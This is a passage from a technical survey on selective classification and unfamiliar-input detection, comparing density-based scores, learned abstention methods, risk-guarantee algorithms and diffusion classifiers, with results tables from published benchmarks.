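The density of a photograph's pixels contains little information about its class, so several methods fit a density to the features of a trained softmax network, usually the values in its last hidden layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. With $f(x)$ for the features, the confidence score is

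$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features vary little. Apart from constants, it is the log density under that class's Gaussian. Xia and Bouganis note that Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, another detection method, also fits Gaussians to the features.

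Applying Bayes' rule to Gaussians with a shared covariance gives a posterior of the same form as a softmax layer. Lee and colleagues found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own softmax, so this generative classifier avoids the low accuracy of early generative models trained on pixels.

However, its distance score, like the nearest distance in the digit experiment, does not depend on the second-best class. If the features of two classes follow $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, the points $x=0$ and $x=2$ get the same score, although only $x=0$ is ambiguous.

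In tests of a CIFAR-10 network on SVHN house numbers, the softmax response had an AUROC of 89.9 percent and the plain distance 93.9 percent. Slightly altering each image to bring it closer to the nearest class and combining distances from several layers raised the distance's AUROC to 99.1 percent. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, the softmax response accepted 68 percent of the house numbers, the plain distance 45 percent and the full method 4 percent. Much of the improvement over the softmax response therefore came from the two added steps.

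The plain distance can be much worse than the softmax response on ordinary errors. Heng and Soh compared the two on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and found an AURC of 0.097 for the softmax response and 0.212 for the distance. The softmax response achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over random ordering, while the distance achieved one quarter.

Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, tested directly whether low feature density predicts a wrong answer. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features without using class labels:

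$$p(f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(f;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of component $k$ and each $\Sigma_k$ is diagonal. The classifier rejects an image if $p(f)$ falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-100, misclassified images tended to have lower feature density. A PixelCNN trained on the pixels gave almost the same range of likelihoods to correctly classified and misclassified images. A VAE and an autoregressive flow, which are more flexible models of the features, were worse at finding errors than the Gaussian mixture.

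Feature density still did no better at detecting ordinary errors than the softmax response after temperature scaling. The two performed similarly for a Wide ResNet with 80 percent accuracy, and density did worse for a DenseNet with 73 percent accuracy. Shao and colleagues suggest that the less accurate DenseNet was less overconfident, making its softmax scores more useful. They plotted detection curves for these errors but not selective risk.

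The table gives their AUROC, in percent, when the unfamiliar images come from other datasets.

| Network and unfamiliar images | Gaussian mixture | Mahalanobis distance | Scaled softmax | PixelCNN on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, SVHN | 95.7 | 94.4 | 80.6 | 20.2 |
| DenseNet, Tiny ImageNet | 96.8 | 95.3 | 74.0 | 82.1 |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 81.4 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 20.2 |
| Wide ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 85.0 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 82.1 |

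The mixture gained 15 and 23 points over the scaled softmax for the DenseNet, but only 2 to 3 points for the Wide ResNet, about as much as results varied between training runs. Density thus helped most with unfamiliar images on the DenseNet, the network where it was the worse of the two scores for ordinary errors. A selective classifier based on the DenseNet would need both scores.

### Features trained to reconstruct the image

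A network trained only to predict labels may discard features that would distinguish unknown classes. Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, trained the features with a generative objective instead. Their model is a VAE with an added linear classifier, which predicts the label from the code $z$. With $q$ for the encoder, training maximises

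$$E_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)+\log p(y\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards reconstruction, the second rewards correct labels and the third keeps the codes close to a simple distribution $p(z)$. Without the first term, the model is a discriminative classifier with the same encoder, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of modelling the image.

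To decide which images to reject, the method first measures how far the codes of each class's correctly classified training images are from the class mean. It fits a Weibull distribution to the largest of these distances and uses the fit to estimate the probability that a new code is an outlier for that class. The printed algorithm rejects an image that is an outlier for at least one class. Taken literally, this rule would reject almost every image, because most images are far from every class but their own.

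The next table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images rejected when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones.

| Training data and unfamiliar images | Softmax network | Variational, no decoder | Variational, with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, SVHN | 30.7 | 32.1 | 88.8 |
| Clothing, CIFAR-10 | 38.8 | 47.1 | 93.0 |
| SVHN, MNIST digits | 23.5 | 24.9 | 70.7 |
| MNIST digits, clothing | 90.7 | 99.9 | 96.6 |

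The decoder made a large difference for models trained on clothing or house numbers but gave no general advantage for those trained on digits. Accuracy with and without the decoder differed by less than half a point. On a test set with equal numbers of clothing images and house numbers, at least 42 percent of the variational model's answers would be wrong at this threshold without a decoder, compared with at least 11 percent with one. The model with the decoder would reach the lower risk by answering 53 percent of the images instead of 81 percent.

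The reject rule never uses the decoder's likelihood, so these gains came from better features rather than from a density score. Adding the decoder had a less consistent effect when the rule used the posterior's entropy, raising the rejection of house numbers from 29 to 39 percent but lowering that of Japanese characters from 72 to 56 percent. Averaging predictions over random dropout of units also helped without a decoder, raising the third row's result from 25 to 95 percent. Mundt and colleagues did not test whether the distances help to find ordinary errors.

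### Adding a novelty score without losing the softmax ranking

The gated system in the digit experiment used a generator's distance to reject images and ignored the CNN's softmax response. Xia and Bouganis designed a score that keeps both kinds of information, called SIRC, short for softmax information retaining combination. It combines a softmax score $S_1$, such as the softmax response, with a second score $S_2$ that tends to be low for unfamiliar inputs:

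$$C=-(S_1^{\max}-S_1)\,\big(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\big)$$

$S_1^{\max}$ is the largest possible value of $S_1$, which is 1 for the softmax response. The constant $a$ is three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$, and $b$ is one divided by the standard deviation, both calculated from familiar data alone. For an input with an average $S_2$, the second factor is 1.05, so the ranking stays close to that of the softmax. The factor rises to 21 when $S_2$ is six standard deviations below the average. An input with that $S_2$ and a softmax response of 0.99 ranks the same as an input with an average $S_2$ and a softmax response of 0.80.

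$S_2$ can be any score that adds information about unfamiliar inputs, and it need not be a density. The published versions use either the size of the feature vector or the negative of the Residual. The Residual is the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

The optimal rule for unknown classes adds a density ratio to the conditional risk, whereas SIRC multiplies its two parts. As the softmax response $S_1$ approaches 1, the first factor, $1-S_1$, approaches zero, so the novelty score $S_2$ has less effect. If the softmax response has rounded to exactly 1, as it did for 343 Omniglot characters in the digit experiment, SIRC gives the highest possible score whatever $S_2$ is. Only calculating $1-S_1$ more precisely could avoid this.

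Xia and Bouganis compared SIRC with other scores on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, where it misclassified 19 percent of known-class images. The second and third columns give the share of unwanted inputs accepted at a threshold that keeps 95 percent of the correct answers. The last three columns give selective risks calculated from those rates for different shares of unknown-class inputs. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and ViM adds a multiple of the Residual score to it.

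| Score | Misclassified inputs accepted | Unknown-class inputs accepted | Risk with no unknown classes | Risk with 10% unknown | Risk with 50% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 52.1% | 43.3% | 0.114 | 0.161 | 0.409 |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 0.147 | 0.183 | 0.387 |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 0.162 | 0.199 | 0.408 |
| SIRC with Residual | 52.1% | 35.0% | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.368 |

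Energy accepted fewer unknown-class inputs than the softmax response but many more misclassified inputs. Given these average rates, Energy had lower risk than the softmax response only when unknown-class inputs made up more than about 30 percent of the test set. SIRC accepted about as few unknown-class inputs as Energy and no more misclassified inputs than the softmax response, so its whole gain over the softmax response at this threshold came from detecting unknown classes.

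SIRC also lost little when its second score, the Residual, was useless. The Residual did worse than chance at ranking unfamiliar images from colonoscopies. ViM accepted 45 percent of these images, and Energy accepted 14 percent. A version of SIRC built on softmax entropy accepted 18.1 percent, compared with 17.6 percent for entropy alone.

### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

Heng and Soh have two ways of estimating $p_c/p_w$, the density of inputs the classifier gets right divided by that of inputs it gets wrong. The first, $\Delta$-MDS, calculates the Mahalanobis score $M$ separately for correctly classified and misclassified training examples and takes the difference:

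$$s_{\Delta\text{-MDS}}(x)=M_{\text{right}}(x)-M_{\text{wrong}}(x)$$

The second, $\Delta$-KNN, uses distances to nearest neighbours. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the distances from the input to its $i$-th nearest right and wrong examples, the score is

$$s_{\Delta\text{-KNN}}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{v_i}{u_i}$$

An input at distance 2 from the right examples and 4 from the wrong ones scores 0.69. An input far from both, at distances 20 and 22, scores 0.10. Both methods start from densities, but the input's overall density cancels in the ratio. A gain on familiar data therefore comes from ranking ordinary errors better.

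Each of these scores can also be added to the logit margin, the difference between the two largest logits. The margin does not depend on density, and temperature scaling does not change how inputs rank by margin.

Heng and Soh tested three classifiers: CLIP, which matches images to written class descriptions; EVA, a large vision transformer trained on labelled images; and a ResNet-50. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, and lower is better. The difference of distances is $\Delta$-KNN for CLIP and $\Delta$-MDS for the others. The last two columns average results over four datasets of unknown classes mixed with ImageNet.

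| Score | CLIP, ImageNet | EVA, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | CLIP, with unknown classes | EVA, with unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 9.08 | 3.32 | 9.67 | 11.6 | 8.20 |
| Logit margin | 4.83 | 2.33 | 8.61 | 9.73 | 6.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.3 | 4.01 | 21.2 | 14.0 | 6.60 |
| Difference of distances | 4.60 | 2.56 | 13.0 | 9.09 | 5.70 |
| Difference plus margin | 3.98 | 2.26 | 8.33 | 8.31 | 5.75 |

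On ordinary ImageNet images, the margin alone achieved 79 to 93 percent of the best combination's improvement over the softmax response, so most of the gain came without using distances. CLIP's large gain may partly reflect an unsuitable temperature, which affects its softmax response but not its margin.

Distances contributed more when the test set included unknown classes, and the margin then achieved only 56 to 57 percent of the best improvement. The plain Mahalanobis distance, the only pure density score in the table, was worse than the softmax response for all three classifiers on ordinary images. With unknown classes, it was better for EVA but still worse for CLIP. The figure of 5.75 for EVA is uncertain because the AURC and normalised AURC reported for that combination are inconsistent.

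These experiments also tested SIRC, and the results differed greatly from those of Xia and Bouganis. On ordinary ImageNet images, SIRC raised the ResNet-50's AURC from 0.097 to 0.189. For inputs within two standard deviations of the average $S_2$, SIRC's second factor lies between 1.01 and 1.37, so SIRC can reorder these inputs only if their softmax responses are fairly close. The difference from Xia and Bouganis's results could come from a network whose softmax responses vary little, or from a different implementation. Until this is resolved, SIRC's advantage is not established beyond the networks it was designed on.

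The combined scores did not always perform better. For the ResNet-50 on a mixture of photographs and sketches, the plain softmax response had a better AURC (0.234) than the best combination (0.241). For a language model that rated product reviews, the best combination lowered the AURC only from 0.122 to 0.119.

The choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of score. Heng and Soh compare EVA's best AURC of 0.0386 with 0.0501 for CLIP, but the CLIP figure includes easier datasets with fewer classes. On the four datasets used for EVA, ImageNet and three shifted versions of it, CLIP's best AURC was 0.0643. EVA's AURC with the plain softmax response was 0.0543, lower than CLIP's with any score tested.

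## Benchmarks of softmax networks with a reject option

Heng and Soh's comparison suggests that a strong softmax network with the simplest confidence score can beat a weaker classifier with an elaborate score. Several large benchmarks measure how well softmax networks perform with a reject option, and their results are the baseline for a generative classifier to beat.

### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed risk

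A user who wants at most 2 percent of answers to be wrong can pick the loosest threshold that meets this target on held-out data, but the risk on new inputs may be higher by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed the selection with guaranteed risk (SGR) algorithm to account for this. The user chooses a target risk $r^*$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and supplies $m$ labelled examples that the network did not train on.

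SGR sorts the examples by confidence score and tries a threshold in the middle. If the network accepts $n$ examples at that threshold and gets $k$ of them wrong, SGR solves this equation for $b$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}$$

The left side is the probability of at most $k$ errors in $n$ answers when the true risk is $b$. If the true risk were above $b$, so few errors would be very unlikely, so $b$ serves as an upper bound. If $b$ is below the target, SGR lowers the threshold to gain coverage, and otherwise it raises it. Each step halves the range, so the search takes $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps. Dividing $\delta$ by this number ensures that all the bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.001$ and ten steps, even 1,000 answers without an error guarantee only that the risk is below about 0.9 percent.

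Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores, the softmax response and one based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and treats variation in the winning class's output as uncertainty. The two scores gave nearly identical risk-coverage curves on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 60 percent coverage, the softmax response had a risk of 10 percent and dropout more than 20 percent, so they used the softmax response in the remaining experiments. The table shows the coverage that SGR achieved on separate test images. In the last row, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's top five.

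| Network and data | Target risk 2% | Target risk 5% | Target risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 96.0% | – |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 44.5% | 59.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 23.2% | 42.8% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 25.9% | 48.8% | 65.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, top five | 59.4% | 88.5% | – |

The risk on the test images stayed below the target in every reported run, but the paper's claim of 99.9 percent certainty does not follow from its figures. For a target risk of 1 percent on CIFAR-10, the network accepted 3,911 of about 5,000 labelled images (78.2 percent) and got about 31 of those wrong (0.79 percent). With these counts and $\delta=0.001$, the equation bounds the risk at about 1.5 percent if $\delta$ is divided among 13 steps, and at 1.3 percent if it is not. The paper reports a bound of 0.99 percent, which corresponds to a failure probability of about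 12 percent.

Even a correct bound holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. At the threshold for a 1 percent target risk, the CIFAR-10 network answered 78.6 percent of test images with a risk of 0.92 percent. If one input in ten then came from an unknown class and the threshold accepted a fifth of those, the risk would rise to 3.6 percent. Running SGR on labelled data that included unknown-class inputs, each counted as an error, would restore the guarantee, but only for that mixture.

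### Networks that learn when to abstain

SGR takes the network as given. Geifman and El-Yaniv expected better results from training the classifier and the reject rule together, and in 2019 they published SelectiveNet, which does so. Pugnana and colleagues describe it along with its main successors. SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output heads. One head, $s$, predicts the class, and another, $k$, gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to accept the input. For a target coverage $c$, training minimises

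$$\alpha\left(\frac{E[\ell(s(x),y)\,k(x)]}{\phi}+\lambda\max(0,\,c-\phi)^2\right)+(1-\alpha)\,E[\ell(v(x),y)]$$

where $\phi=E[k(x)]$ is the coverage and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term is a smooth version of selective risk, so the network can lower it by giving hard examples a small $k$. The second term penalises coverage below the target. A third head, $v$, classifies every example, so that the body still learns from the ones that $k$ rejects. The loss contains $c$, which means that each target coverage needs its own network.

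Deep Gamblers instead adds an abstention output to the softmax and treats classification as a bet. The outputs divide a stake among the classes and a reserve, $s_{0}$, and the loss is $-\log(s_y+s_0/o)$, where $o$ is the payoff for the right class. If no class has a true probability above $1/o$, the expected loss is lowest when the whole stake goes to the reserve. This matches Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $1-1/o$. With $o=2$, for example, an ideal network would abstain completely whenever no class had a probability above $1/2$.

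Self-adaptive training also has an abstention output, but it identifies the hard examples during training. The targets start as the given labels. After some epochs, each update replaces the target $t$ with $\gamma t+(1-\gamma)s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the network's prediction. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of 0.2, ten updates lower that class's target from 1 to 0.48. The loss gives the abstention output a weight of one minus this target, so examples whose labels the network cannot learn push it towards abstaining.

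Other methods do not change the training loss. An ensemble of separately trained networks uses the largest of its averaged class probabilities, or the entropy of the average, as its confidence score. An alternative that needs less compute uses checkpoints saved while training a single network. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, proposed checking when the checkpoints stopped disagreeing with the final prediction. With training time $t$ running from 0 to 1, their simplest score is the smallest value of $1-t^k$ over the checkpoints that disagreed. For $k=1$, an image whose predicted label last changed a fifth of the way through training scores 0.8, and one whose label last changed nine tenths of the way through scores 0.1. Their preferred score averages over many checkpoints, because a single late disagreement may be noise.

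The next table gives some of their results as the percentage coverage at a fixed target error.

| Data and target error | Training dynamics | Self-adaptive training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 86.4 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 84.4 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 71.2 |
| House numbers, 1% | 96.3 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
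| House numbers, 0.5% | 88.1 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| Cats and dogs, 0.5% | 85.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 68.4 |

The softmax response came last in every row, by up to 18 points. The training-dynamics score needs no change to the network, so its advantage presumably comes from ranking the same answers better. The other three methods change both the network and the score, and the table does not show how much each change contributes.

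### A better classifier or a better selector

Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the gains from SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training come from the learned selector or from a better classifier. They took networks trained with each method, discarded the selector, and ranked the same answers by softmax response. Pugnana and colleagues include these variants in their benchmark. Feng and colleagues found that the change improved the risk-coverage curve consistently across coverages and datasets, whereas it should have worsened the curve if the selector were the source of the gains. They concluded that these methods succeed because they train a better classifier, and that learning a separate reject rule adds nothing.

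A "better classifier" could be one that makes fewer errors or one whose softmax outputs are more informative. The swap keeps the predictions fixed, so it shows that the softmax ranks them better than the learned selector does. It does not show how much each kind of improvement contributes to the remaining advantage over ordinary training. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, self-adaptive training also reduced the gap to the perfect-ordering bound, so some of the benefit may come from better ranking.

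Feng and colleagues also added a term to the training loss to encourage low-entropy predictions, because they worried that the extra abstention class leads a network to overfit the easier examples.

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) builds on their result by using the softmax response during training to guide SelectiveNet's selection head. It reports lower selective risk than the original SelectiveNet at all coverages, with the largest gains at low coverage. It also repeats the swap and also finds that SelectiveNet does better when the softmax response replaces its own selector. Similarly, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that training language models to abstain lowered risk at equal coverage mainly by making the answers more accurate, while a strong confidence score applied afterwards was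 about as good at choosing which answers to withhold.

The softmax response still leaves room for improvement. Rabanser and Papernot extended their test, in which a second network predicts the classifier's errors, to photographs of cars. The second network could improve considerably on the softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, and somewhat on self-adaptive training, but not on the ensemble.

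### 523 ImageNet classifiers

If most of the gain comes from the classifier, the choice of network should matter more than the choice of selector. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, with the softmax response as the main score. To compare networks of different accuracy, they measured each network's largest coverage at a required accuracy and its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions on known classes.

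The best network, a vision transformer, was 99 percent accurate at 47 percent coverage and 95 percent accurate at 80 percent coverage. No other type of network reached 99 percent accuracy at a coverage above 30 percent. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, did not reach 95 percent accuracy at any coverage. It made so many confident mistakes that no threshold could exclude them without excluding most of its correct answers.

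EfficientNet-V2-XL nevertheless had higher full-coverage accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller transformer that exceeded 95 percent accuracy at every coverage below one half. Their curves therefore cross. Galil and colleagues' example shows that this can happen between two softmax networks on familiar images. A crossing by itself is thus no evidence for a generative model, even though it looked like a consequence of modelling the images when Wang and colleagues' generative classifiers beat a more accurate CNN at low coverage on the digit mixture.

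Architecture alone does not explain the transformers' lead, because transformers trained in other ways did much worse. The amount of data does not explain it either. The best transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had an AUROC of 88.5 percent. Plex L, a bigger transformer designed for good uncertainty estimates and pretrained on 4 billion images, had 87.7 percent. Galil and colleagues found no clear cause in the training settings.

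To isolate the effect of training methods, they compared pairs of networks that differed only in the method. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another, improved AUROC the most, sometimes even when the imitated network ranked its own answers poorly. Temperature scaling also helped most networks, mainly underconfident ones, which needed a temperature below 1. Rabanser and Papernot measured almost no effect from it on their three CIFAR-100 networks, so the benefit seems to depend on the network. Monte Carlo dropout consistently made the ranking worse, as it had for Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet.

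### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, keeping the network design roughly fixed on each dataset. They tested seven target coverages from 70 to 99 percent. They tuned each method's settings or reused those of a method with the same training loss, and resampled each test set 100 times to estimate chance variation.

The relative error in the table is the selective risk divided by the error rate of a baseline that always predicts the most common training class, measured on the same accepted inputs. The error-predictor method, called REG in the study, trains a classifier on half of the training data and a second model on the other half to predict the classifier's loss.

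| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |
| Error predictor | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble had the best average rank at every coverage, but at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it each time. The plain softmax response was the other top performer in both groups of datasets. The error predictor was already well behind at 99 percent coverage, where rejection can have little effect, probably because its classifier was trained on only half of the data. This fits Feng and colleagues' conclusion, since the selector has to make up for any accuracy lost by weakening the classifier.

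These results are hard to reconcile with the large deficits of the softmax response in Rabanser and colleagues' table. One likely reason is that the studies measured different parts of the risk-coverage curve. Pugnana and colleagues fixed the coverage at 70 percent or more, while the largest deficits appeared at a target error of 0.5 percent, where a few confident mistakes determine how much coverage is possible. Another is the number of datasets, since earlier studies had used ten or fewer. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that the methods are equal, because each network was trained on a single split of the data and resampling the test set does not capture variation between training runs.

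Pugnana and colleagues also ran SGR with $\delta=0.001$ on 16 of the methods. With loose targets, the error rates on test data were well below the target. The strictest target was a tenth of the error rate from always predicting the most common class. At that target, the mean ratio of actual to target error was 0.32 for the ensemble but 2.97 for the error predictor. A mean that far above 1 is hard to reconcile with a failure probability of 0.001, although error rates measured on few accepted inputs are noisy.

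A classifier can also have a low selective risk while answering few inputs from the rarer class. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up a quarter of the inputs or less, most methods rejected that class disproportionately. At 70 percent coverage, its share of the inputs SelectiveNet accepted was on average 0.375 times its share of the data. At that ratio, a class that made up 20 percent of the data would make up 7.5 percent of the accepted inputs. Only two methods avoided this, and both were designed to preserve the ranking of the two classes instead of minimising errors.

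### Unknown classes and shifted images

Pugnana and colleagues also tested the networks on an extreme kind of unfamiliar input, images of random pixel values. A good selective classifier should reject all of these images, but no method did so on every dataset. With thresholds set for 70 percent coverage of familiar images, the ensemble accepted 15 percent of the random images when it used entropy and 22 percent when it used the softmax response. On a dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all of the random images.

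Random pixels should be an easy case for a generative model, because $p_{out}$ is then constant in pixel coordinates and ranking inputs by density gives the same order as ranking them by the density ratio. The benchmark did not test this prediction.

Jaeger and colleagues benchmarked failure detection under more realistic changes, including corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. They evaluated all of these by AURC, and no method beat the plain softmax response overall, although many had been claimed to beat it on one kind of failure. The best confidence score for one kind of failure can be a poor choice for another, as their mixed results with the largest logit showed. Similarly, Galil and colleagues found that dropout worsened the ranking of ordinary errors, but they report that it detected unknown classes well in a companion study.

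*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* argues that the two problems should be treated as one when the aim is reliable answers on the accepted inputs. It also notes that softmax-based scores are sensitive to the scale of the logits, and proposes margins between the raw logits instead.

### What accuracy predicts

Accuracy strongly influences AURC. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95 percent of the time but gives every answer the same confidence. Model B is right 40 percent of the time and always gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Model A has the better (lower) AURC, 0.05 compared with 0.23, although an investor who follows only Model B's confident predictions never loses.

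A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it ranks its answers by confidence. Within a family of similar ImageNet networks, Galil and colleagues usually found a strong correlation between accuracy and AUROC, but it was positive in some families and negative in others. The larger, more accurate networks ranked their answers better in DLA, a convolutional family, whereas ranking got worse with size in XCiT, a transformer family.

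Accuracy is more informative for unknown classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks with higher accuracy on the known classes were generally better at detecting unknown ones. The correlation held across architectures and training losses, on both small images and ImageNet. They also made a simple softmax baseline competitive with methods designed for the task by improving how the classifier was trained. They measured detection, so the result does not by itself give the selective risk. They also studied discriminative networks, and a generative classifier that rejects by density may not follow the same trend.

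### The standard for a generative classifier

None of these benchmarks appears to include a generative classifier. Galil and colleagues' collection includes CLIP, but CLIP does not model the distribution of images. Pugnana and colleagues mention density-based rejection only as related work, and all 18 of their methods use discriminative networks.

To match the best transformer in their results, which is 95 percent accurate at 80 percent coverage on ImageNet, a generative classifier must get at least 76 percent of all images right, even if its confidence scores rank every correct prediction above every wrong one. Of Mackowiak and colleagues' flows, only the two that gave the label the most weight were that accurate, and they modeled the images worst. Matching 99 percent accuracy at 47 percent coverage requires a full-coverage accuracy of only 46.5 percent. All of the flows with a label term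 exceeded that, so whether they could match the 99 percent would depend on how well their confidence scores rank their predictions.

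## Diffusion and autoregressive models used as classifiers

Some recent generative models are accurate enough on ImageNet to match that transformer in principle. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) classified 79.1 percent of the photographs correctly with a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. Matching the transformer at 80 percent coverage would require 76 percent, so the diffusion model would have to reject very few of its correct answers. Whether it would do so depends on its confidence score, but most studies of such classifiers measure only accuracy.

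### Classifying an image by denoising it

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In training, it learns to predict the noise added to an image, given the noisy image and its class label. The right label should make this prediction more accurate, so choosing the label with the smallest error is a way to classify the image.

Zimmermann and colleagues built an early classifier of this type, the score-based model that came within half a point of a softmax network on CIFAR-10. Their network estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The image follows a smooth path to pure noise, defined by an equation based on the score, and a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula gives the image's likelihood. The classifier solves this equation once per label and picks the label under which the image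 is most likely. Zimmermann and colleagues used one network with the label as an input because separate networks for each class trained unstably and overfitted.

Li and colleagues replaced the likelihood with something simpler, the average denoising error. Their diffusion classifier draws a noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000 and some random noise $\epsilon$, then mixes the noise into the image:

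$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and the image fades into the noise. The model predicts the noise once for each class $c$, and the classifier records the squared error of each prediction. It repeats this for $N$ draws, averages the errors for each class and picks the class with the smallest average:

$$e_c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\epsilon_i-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t_i},c)\rVert^2,\qquad \hat y=\arg\min_c e_c,\qquad p(c\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{-e_c}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j}}$$

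The posterior formula assumes that all classes are equally common. It uses $-e_c$ to approximate $\log p(x\mid c)$, because diffusion models are trained on a lower bound on the log-likelihood that consists mostly of such errors.

A diffusion classifier must use the same noise draws for every class. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, the error varied widely between draws, but the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" varied much less. With separate draws for each class, even thousands of samples would not distinguish the classes reliably.

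The invented example below has two classes and five shared draws. The errors here measure how far the denoised image is from the original, so they grow with the amount of noise.

| Noise added | Error under "healthy" | Error under "effusion" | Smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 0.021 | 0.020 | effusion |
| Little | 0.048 | 0.046 | effusion |
| Medium | 0.095 | 0.091 | effusion |
| Much | 0.180 | 0.176 | effusion |
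| Very much | 0.390 | 0.410 | healthy |
| Average | 0.147 | 0.149 | healthy |

The average favours "healthy" because the noisiest draw outweighs the other four, whereas a majority vote over the draws favours "effusion" by four to one. Another advantage of the vote is that it does not depend on whether the model predicts the noise or the clean image. At a given noise level, the two kinds of error differ only by a factor common to all classes, which changes each draw's weight in the average but not its vote.

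### Denoising error as a confidence score

The classifier's weighting of the noise levels has a large effect on accuracy. When Li and colleagues used the weights from the actual likelihood bound, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.1 to 74.0 percent. The score that classifies best is therefore not the best available estimate of the likelihood, and a reject rule that also used density might need to calculate that estimate separately.

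Using an unweighted average instead of the bound's weighted sum also changes the scale of the errors. The change in scale cannot alter the chosen class, but it acts like a temperature on the posterior. With 1,000 classes, the risk-coverage curve could therefore depend on a scale that nobody has tuned for it.

Like other classifier posteriors, this one can assign high probability to a known class when the image belongs to an unknown one, even if the model denoises the image badly under every label. Detectors based on diffusion reconstruction flag such images by the size of the error, and a diffusion classifier could do the same.

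### Rejecting uncertain medical images

*Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty for Free* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) tested diffusion classifiers with rejection on two tasks. The first was to separate CheXpert chest X-rays with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from those with no findings. The second was to recognise melanoma in ISIC photographs of skin lesions. The researchers balanced both datasets so that half the images showed disease, and kept a tenth for testing (about 2,040 X-rays and 1,020 skin images).

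The diffusion classifiers are two models trained from scratch and a version of Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, fine-tuned with class descriptions as prompts. Each classifier took a majority vote over 501 noise draws. The table compares their accuracy with that of several softmax networks.

| Classifier | CheXpert | ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 94.8% |
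| Swin-B | 86.1% | 95.9% |
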